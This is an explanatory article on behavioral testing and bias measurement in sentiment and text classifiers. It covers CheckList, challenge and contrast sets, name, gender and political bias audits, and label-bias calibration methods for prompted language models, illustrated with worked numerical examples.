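*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" to test negation. Two negations ("didn't", "can't say I"), two verbs ("love", "like") and three things ("food", "flight", "service") give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, all of which should be negative. If a classifier labels four positive, its failure rate is 33%. Google's commercial sentiment classifier failed on 76.4% of the sentences from this template.

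Swapping the name in a neutral sentence should change neither its label nor its score. "I talked to Adam yesterday" and "I talked to Jamel yesterday" should both be neutral, with the same score. If the swap lowers the score from −0.17 to −0.22, and the classifier labels everything below −0.2 negative, the label changes. The same drop in the score for "Adam feels ecstatic" would leave its label positive. Researchers therefore compare scores as well as labels, and they average over many names from each group because a single pair is weak evidence of bias.

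### CheckList

Ribeiro and colleagues based their method, CheckList, on software engineering, where developers often test a program without looking at its code. It has three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with an obvious label, like the negation template above. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the label, such as replacing one city with another. A directional expectation test makes a change that should not move the score in a particular direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet at an airline should not make its sentiment score more positive. Invariance and directional tests don't need labeled data, because they only compare outputs before and after the change. The researchers ignored changes in probability of 0.1 or less to exclude trivial fluctuations.

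They tested commercial classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on movie reviews. The table gives the failure rates on some of the tests.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neutral sentence ("That is a private aircraft") | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| Change a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
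| Change a location | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Negate a negative ("The food is not poor") | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negate a neutral sentence ("This aircraft is not private") | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| Negate at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

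BERT and RoBERTa were at a disadvantage on neutral sentences because their training data had only positive and negative labels, so the researchers counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of positive was between 1/3 and 2/3. The lack of neutral labels doesn't explain the commercial classifiers' errors. Microsoft's classifier made no errors on plain neutral sentences but failed on 40% of those with a negation, perhaps because "not" is common in complaints.

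The usual benchmark gave little sign of these problems. BERT was 91.5% accurate on the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, yet it failed simple negation tests.

CheckList also exposed errors that experienced developers had missed. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the team responsible for Microsoft's classifier, which already had its own benchmarks for negation and emojis. The team thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many previously unknown bugs.

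In a second trial, 18 practitioners spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found 2.2 significant bugs on average. Those who received a list of language skills to test found 5.5, and those who also received the template tools found 6.2. Most of the benefit came from the list, even though the templates raised the number of sentences per test from 5 to 198. Each group had only six people. Participants rated the severity of the bugs themselves, but a new participant's ratings gave nearly the same totals.

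### Sentences that every model misclassified

CheckList can only find errors that someone thinks to test for. *Sentiment analysis is not solved!* (2019) started from errors that classifiers had made. The researchers used six English datasets to train four classifiers: BERT, two older neural networks and a model that only counts words. They collected the 1,113 test sentences that all four misclassified and annotated them for 18 phenomena, such as negation and sarcasm. They also judged that 277 of the original labels, about a quarter, were wrong, which left a challenge set of 836 sentences.

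The most frequent annotations were no sentiment (214 sentences), mixed sentiment (185) and non-standard spelling (180), which includes hashtags. Negation (97) and sarcasm or irony (58) were less frequent. These are counts rather than error rates, so a phenomenon may rank high only because it is common.

Among sentences with negations, the researchers also compared 100 that the classifiers got right with 100 that they got wrong. In 80% of the sentences they got right, but only 25% of those they got wrong, the negation did not apply to the words that expressed sentiment. The researchers concluded that classifiers learn to ignore most negations. This would explain why BERT did well on benchmark sentences with negations but badly on CheckList's, in which the negation always matters.

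A challenge set can also show what a change to a model improves, but it overstates the improvement in new models. The researchers trained a second BERT on sentiment labels for phrases as well as whole sentences, and accuracy on the challenge set rose from 23.0% to 31.1%. But 361 of the 836 sentences came from the dataset used to train the first BERT, which had by definition misclassified all of them, so almost any other model would get some of those right. The differences between phenomena are more informative. Accuracy rose from 23.9% to 38.6% on negation but fell slightly on irony.

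### Contrast sets and later models

A contrast set avoids this selection problem because it is built by editing ordinary test examples, whether or not a model got them right. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020) proposed testing models on groups of texts that differ only slightly but often have different labels. An editor might change "a gripping two hours" to "a grueling two hours" without changing the rest of the review. The main measure is consistency, the share of groups in which the model labels every text correctly. If each group has one positive and one negative text, a classifier that always gives both the same label is 50% accurate but has a consistency of zero.

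By 2023, the best sentiment classifiers did well on such tests. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters. The best result on edited movie reviews was 95.7%, compared with 99.6% on the originals. Other tasks remained difficult. Models that detect duplicate questions were at least 89% accurate on the standard test, but none reached 95% on even half of the task's CheckList tests.

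The movie reviews were all positive or negative, so these results don't show whether the classifiers can recognize neutral text. A long review also contains many clues to its sentiment, whereas "This aircraft is not private" contains none.

Negation still causes problems for current models, at least in other tasks. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compared the answers of eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, to prompts with and without a negation. The models changed their answer only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time when the negation was added. The six open models changed their answer less often when they had been more confident in the original one. A model that fails this test may still classify "The food is not poor" correctly, because it only has to choose among a few sentiment labels rather than find a new answer.

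### Supposedly neutral words

Researchers can also use edits to measure how far a single word shifts the label. Garg, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Measuring Token-Level Sentiment Bias in Pre-trained Language Models with Prompts*, tested 400 words that a sentiment dictionary lists as neutral. They used 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative reviews, mainly with versions of RoBERTa. After each review they added "It was" and a blank, and labeled the review positive if the model gave "great" a higher probability than "terrible". Then they appended one of the neutral words to the review 5, 10 or 15 times and measured accuracy again. A word has a positive bias if adding it makes the model misclassify more negative reviews.

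The strength of the bias is

q = (1/n) × sum over K of (N − P) / K²

where K is the number of times the word appears, n is the number of values of K, and N and P are the drops in accuracy on negative and positive reviews. Suppose five copies of a word lower accuracy on negative reviews from 90% to 84% and raise it on positive reviews from 90% to 93%. N is then 0.06 and P is −0.03, so this value of K adds 0.09 / 25 = 0.0036 to the sum. If it took ten copies to produce the same change, they would add only 0.0009.

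Garg and colleagues found a bias in 157 of the 400 words (39.25%). They checked the result with a second test, which measured whether each word was more likely to fill the blank after positive or negative reviews. The two tests agreed on all the positively biased words and 70% of the negatively biased ones.

This agreement makes it unlikely that the biases are random, but it doesn't show how much they matter in ordinary text, where people rarely repeat a word five times. Repeating any word might change the model's prediction, and the test doesn't rule this out because it compares the altered review with the original rather than with a review that ends in some other repeated word. The dictionary may also be wrong about some words. "Refund" describes a neutral event, but people mostly mention refunds when they are dissatisfied.

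In the second test, fine-tuning increased the number of biased words by 125% in the smaller RoBERTa and 268% in the larger one. Chen and colleagues had suggested that fine-tuning suppresses such associations. The findings may differ because Chen and colleagues' training data had a neutral class, whereas Garg and colleagues' models could output only "great" or "terrible".

### Names, gender and occupations

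In tests for social bias, the edit changes who the text is about. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which has 8,640 sentences built from 11 templates. Seven templates contain an emotion word, as in "The conversation with {person} was {emotion}", and four are neutral, as in "I saw {person} in the market". The {person} slot holds either a first name associated with African Americans or European Americans, or a phrase such as "my son" or "my daughter".

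They tested 219 systems entered in a competition to score the emotion or sentiment of tweets from 0 to 1. For each system, they calculated the average difference in score between matched sentences and tested whether it was statistically significant. Of the 36 systems that scored sentiment, 29 gave higher scores to sentences with European American names, 4 to those with African American names, and 3 showed no significant difference. For gender, 22 gave higher scores to sentences about women, 9 to those about men, and 5 showed no significant difference.

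The average differences were small, at most 3% of the scale, but changing one gendered word moved a score by as much as 34%. Gender differences tended to be larger in the neutral sentences, where a small shift matters most.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested a simple word-counting model trained only on the competition's tweets. It gave slightly higher sentiment scores to sentences with African American names, while most systems gave them lower scores. The bias in the other systems may therefore have come from the dictionaries and pre-trained models that many of them used.

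*Good Secretaries, Bad Truck Drivers?* (Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi, 2019) reports a similar reversal. The study tested three models trained on the same movie reviews, using 800 sentences such as "This woman is a pilot" that combined 20 pairs of male and female nouns with 20 occupations. On average, a word-counting model gave female sentences a 0.035 higher probability of being positive than male sentences, and an older neural network gave them a 0.077 higher probability. BERT gave male sentences a 0.040 higher probability.

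The training reviews that mentioned women were more positive than those that mentioned men, which explains the two simpler models' results. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi suggest that BERT's higher scores for men came from its pre-training. However, one of the 20 noun pairs accounts for about half of the average gap of 0.040. BERT scored "spinster" 0.404 lower than "bachelor", and the two words are hardly equivalent in everyday use. When the researchers replaced the occupation with "person", BERT scored women 0.039 higher than men.

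The simpler models also scored "secretary" highly, because the training data included favorable reviews of a 2002 film called *Secretary*. BERT did not have this spurious cue.

### Politicians' names

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) audited a model they had built to score the sentiment of Polish political texts from 0 to 100. They gave it the names of 24 politicians with no other text, and the scores ranged from 42.3 to 56.6. Names affected the scores more in neutral sentences (standard deviation 4.35) than in political ones (1.29).

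Party and gender together explained about two thirds of the variation in the bare names' scores. The analysis covered only 22 politicians, two of them women, and its five variables would explain about a quarter of the variation by chance. But when the researchers shuffled the scores at random, they rarely found a relationship as strong (p = 0.008).

To find the source of the bias, they removed the 459 training texts that mentioned these politicians, less than 6% of the training data, and retrained the model. Party and gender now explained 42% of the variation between bare names. For political sentences, the figure fell from 66% to 10%, no more than would be expected by chance. The removed texts were therefore responsible for much of the bias.

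Plisiecki and colleagues largely blame the annotators' political views. But the texts about the ruling party, which received the lowest scores, may have been more critical. A model could learn the same association from accurate labels.

### Replications in newer models

*No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) reports results for small open language models on the Equity Evaluation Corpus. All of the models assigned slightly higher emotional intensity to sentences about women. The direction of the racial difference varied between models, and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama it also varied between emotions.

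Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, extended the tests on politicians to 1,319 names, 450 sentences from European news, seven models and six languages. They excluded sentences in which a new name would create a false statement, such as those that call Donald Trump the US president. To measure inconsistency, they calculated the entropy of the labels that a model gave to each sentence across all the names:

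H = −sum over labels of p × log(p)

Here p is the share of names for which the model chose that label. H is zero if the label never changes. If the label is neutral for 90% of names and negative for 10%, H is 0.47 with base-2 logarithms.

All 42 combinations of model and language were inconsistent. The models generally favored left-wing and centrist politicians over far-right ones. When the researchers replaced each name with an invented one that suggested the same gender, age and country, the inconsistency fell and accuracy rose slightly in most cases. This suggests that the models had been relying on associations with the politicians. Larger models had stronger biases.

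### Whether the wording determines the result

Templates produce short, stiff sentences that few people would write, so a bias that appears in them might not affect real text. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) tested this by swapping names in sentences from news, tweets, financial texts and fact-checks, then comparing each name's bias score there with its score in generated templates. The correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.98.

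This is good evidence that templates identify which names a model favors, but not that they measure how much the names matter. The bias score for a name in a sentence is

(score with this name − average score over all names) / standard deviation over all names

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the effect, so a model whose scores vary by 0.001 between names can get the same result as one whose scores vary by 0.1. GPT-5.1 had rewritten some of the real sentences to remove details such as gender and specific policies, so the real sentences were not entirely natural either.

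A second objection is that the result depends on the words chosen. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) tested a fine-tuned RoBERTa for gender bias using seven templates from the Equity Evaluation Corpus and 40 rewordings that kept their meaning. One rewording changed "The situation makes {person} feel {emotion}" to "{person} is feeling {emotion} due to the situation". Thirteen of the 40 rewordings led to a different conclusion from the original template.

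The wording of test sentences also affected bias measurements in other tasks. In natural language inference, changing a template from active to passive voice reversed the direction of the gender bias. In toxicity detection, rewording more than doubled the measured gaps between identity groups in how often the model missed toxic comments. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reports findings consistent with these for a wider set of models. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between names to fill a blank, and found that their preferences depended heavily on the sentence.

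The sentiment results are more consistent than the figure of 13 in 40 suggests. Of the 40 rewordings, 28 showed a significant bias in favor of men, 11 showed none, and one showed a bias in favor of women. A single template is therefore unreliable, but a large set can still show the overall direction of bias. The 2026 audit took this approach, using about 1,000 templates per task, although Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that their scores remain sensitive to phrasing.

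### From a failure to its cause

A failed test shows that the model makes an error but not why. Suppose a classifier labels "The food is not poor" as negative. It may ignore "not", treat "not" as a negative word, or be biased toward the negative label regardless of the text.

Additional sentences can narrow down the explanations for a classifier's result. A classifier that ignores "not" will label "The food is not great" positive, while one that treats "not" as negative, or that generally favors negative labels, will label it negative. A neutral sentence such as "The food is on the table" helps to distinguish the last two, because only a general preference for negative labels would affect a sentence without "not".

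Even a complete set of such tests does not show which parts of the network produce the error. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) combines tests of this kind with experiments on the model's internal components. On sentences about factual and everyday relations, the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, failed to respond correctly to negation in about 25% of cases with one template and 100% with another. The researchers then intervened on the model's layers and attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) to find which ones process negation.

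## Preference for one label whatever the text says

A classifier that labels "The food is on the table" negative may favor the negative label for every text. In a prompted model, researchers can measure such a label bias through the margin (positive logit minus negative logit), which is roughly the sum of two parts:

margin = evidence from the text + offset

The evidence varies from text to text, but the offset is the same for all of them. If the offset is positive, texts with mildly negative evidence also get the positive label at the default cutoff of zero, which produces class skew.

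### How an offset skews the labels

Suppose a model gives ten reviews these margins:

| True label | Margins |
|---|---|
| Negative | −1.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.1 |
| Positive | 1.9, 2.3, 2.6, 3.0, 3.4 |

With the cutoff at zero, the model labels nine reviews positive and gets only 6 of 10 right. But every positive review has a higher margin than every negative one, so the model would get all ten right with any cutoff between 1.1 and 1.9.

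An analyst can find such a cutoff without knowing the true labels. The mean of the ten margins is 14.7 / 10 = 1.47. Subtracting it from each margin puts the negative reviews between −2.47 and −0.37 and the positive ones between 0.43 and 1.93, so a cutoff at zero classifies all ten correctly. A text whose words favor neither label would have a margin of about 1.5, and therefore a positive label, before the subtraction and a margin close to zero after it.

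This method assumes that the batch contains about as many positive texts as negative ones. If the batch contains only the five positive reviews, the method subtracts their mean of 2.64 and leaves −0.74, −0.34, −0.04, 0.36 and 0.76. Three of the five are then classified as negative, although the uncorrected model classified all five correctly.

More generally, the negative reviews average 0.30 and the positive ones 2.64, so in a large batch of similar reviews the mean is

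0.30 + 2.34 × (share of positive reviews)

This lies between 1.1 and 1.9 only if the positive share is between 34% and 68%. Outside that range, the correction hides real differences in opinion. If 20% of reviews are positive in one month and 80% in another, and the analyst recalculates the mean each month, the corrected model gives positive shares of 52% and 64%.

### Majority, recency and common-token bias

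In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) traced label bias in prompted models to three tendencies. They mainly tested versions of GPT-3, a model from 2020, with prompts containing a few labeled examples before the text to be classified. For sentiment they used SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences, each either positive or negative.

A model with majority-label bias tends to choose the most common label among the examples in its prompt, and one with recency bias tends to choose the label closest to the end of the prompt. When three positive examples came before one negative example, a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters labeled nearly 90% of the sentences negative, so recency bias outweighed majority-label bias. In another prompt, which had two examples, swapping their order reduced accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

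Common-token bias is a model's preference for words that were frequent in its training text. On a dataset with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". How often the model chose a topic correlated at 0.67 with how often the topic's name appeared on the web.

Zhao and colleagues found that the combined effect of the three biases is usually a simple shift in the scores. For one sentiment prompt, raising the threshold for a positive label from a probability of 50% to 68% (a margin of 0.75) would have made the model 94% accurate.

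Two sources of bias don't always simply add up. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) studied an already lenient language model that judges whether answers are acceptable. A surplus of "accept" examples made it accept far more answers, but an equal surplus of "reject" examples had little effect, and its verdicts stayed close to those of human judges.

### Three ways to estimate the offset

Contextual calibration, the correction that Zhao and colleagues proposed, keeps the prompt and its examples but replaces the text with something that has no content, such as "N/A". Each label's probability for the real text is then divided by its probability for the empty one:

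corrected score = p(label | text) / p(label | "N/A")

The correction divides each label's probability for a text by that label's probability for "N/A", then picks the label with the highest result. In one prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. After the correction, a text needs a probability above 61.8% to count as positive. This moves the cutoff for the margin, the log of the positive probability divided by the negative probability, from zero to log(0.618 / 0.382) = 0.48.

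The calibration method assumes that an unbiased model would score all labels equally on empty input, and that the bias on "N/A" is the same as on real texts. The bias estimate depends on which empty input is used. In one test on SST-2, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man." The researchers therefore averaged over several inputs.

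Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, started from a different problem. A language model divides its probability among all possible wordings of an answer, so a rare wording gets a low score even if its meaning is right. Asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, a model may give most of the probability to "bathtub", which leaves little for "whirlpool bath", the correct option on the list. Their correction divides by the label's probability after a short phrase that is typical of the task:

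corrected score = p(label | text) / p(label | task phrase)

One way to correct for a model's preference for certain labels is to divide each label's probability given the text by its probability given only a short phrase that fits the task. For a question about causes, the phrase can be just "because". The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between text and label, which measures how much the text raises the label's probability. The method assumes that the label's probability after the short phrase reflects how likely the model is to use that label in this kind of task.

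Batch calibration uses real texts instead. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, average each label's score over a batch of unlabeled texts and subtract the result:

corrected score = log p(label | text) − average of log p(label | text) over the batch

With two labels, this method is the same as the mean subtraction in the worked example and relies on the same assumption about the mix of classes. With three labels, each label has its own average, so the method can also correct a bias against the neutral label.

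Zhou and colleagues developed batch calibration because the "N/A" input used in contextual calibration can itself be misleading. In a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, the prompt has a slot for each, and a model may treat "N/A" in both as a matching pair. On this task, contextual calibration reduced the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, from 81.2% to 56.9%, while batch calibration raised it to 82.5%. Averaged over 13 tasks, accuracy was 66.2% without correction, 62.4% with contextual calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration.

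The table shows how the three corrections changed accuracy on SST-2.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Correction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 2.7B | 0 | Contextual | 57.2% | 71.4% |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 8 | Contextual | 54.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-3 175B | 8 | Contextual | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 0 | PMI | 54.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3 175B | 0 | PMI | 63.6% | 71.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 2 | Batch | 93.6% | 95.4% |

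The gains are large where the uncorrected model was close to 50% accuracy and small or absent where it was already accurate. If only shifting a model's scores improves it by 28 points, the model must already have had much of the information needed to classify the sentences.

Zhou and colleagues report that about ten unlabeled texts are enough for batch calibration. That may be too few when the margins of the two classes lie close together. In the worked example, the expected mean falls in the right range only if four to six of the ten reviews are positive, which happens in only about two-thirds of random batches from a balanced population. Users with labeled texts can also tune how much of the average to subtract, which raised mean accuracy over the 13 tasks by about one point.

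### Label collapse

In extreme cases, a model gives almost every text the same label. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, call this label collapse. They count a model as collapsed if it gives the same one of two labels at least 80% of the time and is no more than 60% accurate on balanced data.

The researchers tested five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Llama 3 Instruct and Qwen3.5 Base generate text from left to right. LLaDA Base, LLaDA Instruct and iLLaDA Base are diffusion language models, which start from masked tokens and fill them in over several passes. They used 20 pairs of label words, prompts with 4 to 30 examples, and four ways of ordering the examples. Each condition had 200 test texts, half from each class, taken from either SST-2 sentences or statements in XSTest, a dataset for safety classification.

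The table shows the share of texts that received the first label of the pair when the prompt contained eight examples alternating between the two labels. The correct share is always 50%.

| Label words | LLaDA Base | iLLaDA Base | LLaDA Instruct | Llama 3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive/negative | 89% | 50% | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| strong/weak | 49% | 48% | 47% | 59% | 48% |
| kind/cruel | 100% | 48% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
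| clean/toxic | 100% | 43% | 100% | 61% | 46% |
| safe/unsafe | 35% | 0% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| circle/square | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first three rows use the same movie reviews with different label words, such as "strong" or "kind" for a positive review. All five models worked with "strong" and "weak", so the reviews were not too difficult. But when the labels were "positive" and "negative", four of the models labeled about 90% of the reviews "positive".

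Majority-label bias cannot explain these results, because each prompt had four examples of each label. Recency bias would have had the opposite effect on the sentiment pair, since the last example was negative. For some other pairs, the order of the examples determined which label the models favored. With "ancient" and "modern", three models answered "ancient" at least 93% of the time when the examples alternated, but all five favored "modern" when the examples were grouped by label.

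Accuracy alone doesn't reveal a collapse onto one label. On balanced data, a model that always gives the same answer is 50% accurate, the same as one that guesses at random. LLaDA Base was about 51% accurate on positive/negative and labeled 89% of the reviews positive, including about 90% of the positive reviews and 88% of the negative ones. A constant offset can't fully explain this, because if the margins had still ranked the reviews correctly, the 11% labeled negative would all have been negative reviews, and accuracy would have been 61%.

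The margin is a better warning sign. Across 1,502 conditions, Guo and Yuan predicted a collapse whenever the margin was more than 3 above or below zero. This rule had a precision of 92.5% and a recall of 84.7%, and requires no labeled texts.

To find out where the preference comes from, they removed all the examples and measured the margin again. This zero-shot preference pointed in the same direction as the collapse in 33 of the 45 combinations of model and label pair that had collapsed (73%), compared with about half expected by chance. When the zero-shot margin was more than 1 in either direction, the two matched in 24 of 29 combinations (83%).

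The models preferred the more common label word in only 7 of the 14 cases where one word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, so common-token bias does not explain the preferences in any simple way. In Llama 3 and iLLaDA, the difference between the label words appeared only in the last few layers.

Examples can also override or create a preference. Without examples, iLLaDA and LLaDA Base both leaned towards "positive", giving it average probabilities of 70% and 77%. With examples, iLLaDA classified the reviews well, but LLaDA Base collapsed. When the labels were "safe" and "unsafe", iLLaDA leaned slightly towards "safe" without examples but always answered "unsafe" with four or more examples.

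### Which corrections repaired the collapse

Guo and Yuan tried the three corrections on 45 collapsed conditions, selected separately from the 45 combinations above. All had eight examples in the prompt. A condition counts as repaired here if each label was used less than 80% of the time. Contextual calibration repaired 16, a version of the PMI correction repaired 4, and batch calibration repaired all 45. Batch calibration also restored accuracy in 36 of the 45, and accuracy reached at least 89% in 25 of those 36.

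The figure of 36 is more informative than the 45. Subtracting the mean usually puts a large share of the margins on each side of zero, so it tends to balance the labels even if the margins are pure noise. In the other nine conditions, the corrected margins contained no information about the right label. The test sets were also evenly split between the classes, which is the ideal case for batch calibration.

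The low figure for PMI is little evidence about the original method. Holtzman and colleagues divide by the label's probability after a fixed phrase, whereas Guo and Yuan subtracted the margin for the same text without any examples, which removes some of the text's evidence along with the preference.

Contextual calibration often failed because it underestimated the offset. For example, if the average margin is 5 and the margin for "N/A" is 2, subtracting 2 leaves an average of 3, and nearly every text keeps its positive label. Among the most severe collapses, the method repaired none of the 18 in which the offset on empty input was less than 55% of the average margin, and four of the five in which the offset was at least 80%.

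The contrast was even greater in a follow-up test with four news-topic labels, where batch calibration repaired 824 of 894 collapsed conditions and contextual calibration repaired only 49.

### Why sentiment accuracy was close to chance

*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) reports much higher accuracy on the same dataset, SST-2. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the successor to the Llama model that collapsed, was 93.4% accurate zero-shot and 93.3% accurate with a few examples.

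The prompt probably explains much of the gap. A typical zero-shot prompt, such as the one in *ZeroTuning* (2025), begins "Classify the sentence into one of the following sentiments: positive or negative." Guo and Yuan's prompts contained only sentences, each followed by "Answer:" and a label. With no instruction, mention of sentiment or list of possible labels, the model had to infer the task from the examples. The labels don't explain the gap, since "positive" and "negative" are the usual words for this task.

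The prompts that produced near-chance results contained at least four examples, so those results are not zero-shot. When the researchers removed the examples, at least 98% of the outputs matched neither label in 47 of 50 conditions. Those prompts had no instruction either, so nothing in them indicated which words the models should answer with.

Whether a bare prompt works depends on the model and the label words, so the prompt alone does not explain the bias. iLLaDA was 87% to 96% accurate with the bare prompt, and the other four models could use it when the labels were "strong" and "weak". With four examples in a similarly sparse format, the largest GPT-3 was 93.6% accurate and the 2.7-billion-parameter version was 59.1% accurate. In an earlier version of the experiment, even a single space after "Answer:" changed the direction of the bias.

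Bias can remain even when a prompt works fairly well, and it need not favor "positive". *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* reports that Gemini 1.5 Flash, given a basic prompt, was 85% accurate on SST-2 but correctly labeled 99% of negative sentences and only 72% of positive ones. The near-chance figures therefore apply to particular combinations of model, prompt and label words, and are a poor guide to how well these models classify sentiment in normal use. Running the same five models with an instruction added would show how much of the collapse happened because the prompt lacked one.

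### Labels of different lengths

Many tasks have labels longer than one word, such as "very positive" on a five-point sentiment scale. A model scores such a label by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A three-token label with a probability of 0.6 for each token scores 0.6³ = 0.22, which is lower than a one-token label with a probability of 0.25. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) calls this label length bias.

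Scoring only the first token avoids the problem but makes "very positive" and "very negative" indistinguishable. Length normalization instead takes the *n*th root of the probability of a label with *n* tokens, but this favors labels whose later tokens are easy to predict. For example, "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &", which raises the label's score regardless of the text.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense combine length normalization with contextual calibration. Their method, normalized contextual calibration (NCC), takes the *n*th root and then divides by the same quantity for empty input:

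corrected score = p(label | text)^(1/n) / p(label | empty input)^(1/n)

An invented example shows how the scoring rules differ. On empty input, "Health" has a probability of 0.05, and the three tokens of "Business & Finance" have probabilities of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.0125. For an article about a hospital, "Health" rises to 0.20 and the three tokens rise to 0.10, 0.8 and 0.8.

| Scoring rule | Health | Business & Finance | Chosen label |
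|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.20 | 0.064 | Health |
| Length-normalized probability | 0.20 | 0.40 | Business & Finance |
| Contextual calibration | 0.20 / 0.05 = 4.0 | 0.064 / 0.0125 = 5.1 | Business & Finance |
| NCC | 4.0 | 0.40 / 0.23 = 1.7 | Health |

Contextual calibration fails here because it multiplies the small increases for all three tokens, and their product outweighs the larger increase for "Health". NCC prevents this, but its root also weakens real evidence for a long label.

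The researchers tested NCC on eight datasets with multi-token labels. For Llama 3.1 8B with five examples in the prompt, average macro-F1 was 54.2% with plain probabilities, 54.7% with length normalization, 15.4% with contextual calibration and 63.5% with NCC. On a dataset with 77 types of banking query, NCC raised macro-F1 from 37.8% to 59.5%.

But on five-point sentiment, the correction reduced macro-F1 from 42.3% to 38.2%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest that it was unnecessary there because five examples were enough to show the model every label. The same reasoning applies to a news dataset with four topics, where macro-F1 fell from 83.8% to 78.0%.

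Label length does not explain the collapses described earlier. Guo and Yuan tried NCC on 15 collapsed conditions, and it repaired none of them. They also tested three more label pairs in which both words have the same number of tokens, and several models still collapsed. With "new" and "old", for example, four of the five models collapsed to "old".

### Calibrating on a balanced sample

Batch calibration goes wrong when one class is much more common than the other. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, avoid this by calculating the average scores on a separate sample with equal numbers of texts from each class. In the worked example, such a sample would give a cutoff of about 1.47, and all five positive reviews would keep their correct label even if they made up the whole batch. Someone has to label the sample, but about 100 items were generally enough for stable results.

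They tested 12 models from the Falcon, Gemma and Llama families on questions with two, three or four possible answers. To measure bias, they used the total variation distance between the true and predicted label shares:

bias = ½ × sum over labels of |true share − predicted share|

In the worked example, the true shares are 50% and 50% and the predicted shares are 90% and 10%, so the bias is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. On yes/no questions about short stories, Llama 3.1 8B had a bias of 0.41 and an accuracy of 59.0%. Correction with the balanced sample raised its accuracy by 28.9 percentage points, compared with 26.5 for batch calibration and 11.8 for contextual calibration.

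No method was best in every case. On one of the two natural language inference datasets, contextual calibration improved the same model's accuracy by 11.7 points, more than twice as much as either alternative. This is surprising because Zhou and colleagues had considered "N/A" unsuitable for tasks that involve pairs of sentences. On multiple-choice questions with four options, where the model already had little bias, contextual calibration reduced accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points, while the other two methods changed it by less than one point.

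The models tended to answer "No" to the yes/no questions. Chen and colleagues had worded their sentiment prompts to counter the opposite tendency, so it isn't safe to assume the direction of a label bias without measuring it.

Reusing an old correction is also unsafe. Bhatt and Ivanova took the averages from one setting and applied them in another that differed only in the dataset, the model or the prompt. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. Only 21.9% of transfers between datasets succeeded, along with 10.4% of transfers between models and 10.4% of transfers between prompts. A user who rewords a prompt should therefore estimate the offset again.

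### Fault detection in computer logs

Label bias can also affect tasks unrelated to sentiment. In *TriCalRAG*, a benchmark for fault diagnosis, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) had language models label short extracts from computer logs as normal or anomalous. Half the extracts in each of the four datasets were anomalous.

With zero-shot prompts, a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model labeled at least 98.7% of the extracts in three of the datasets as anomalous, and its accuracy on those datasets was 50.0% to 50.7%. This failure is hard to see from F1 for the anomalous class, since always answering "anomalous" gives an F1 of 0.67.

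Patel and colleagues then tested whether calibration would help. They compared 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and flagged those that labeled fewer than 15% or more than 85% of extracts anomalous. They flagged 11 combinations without calibration, 10 with contextual calibration and 12 with batch calibration.

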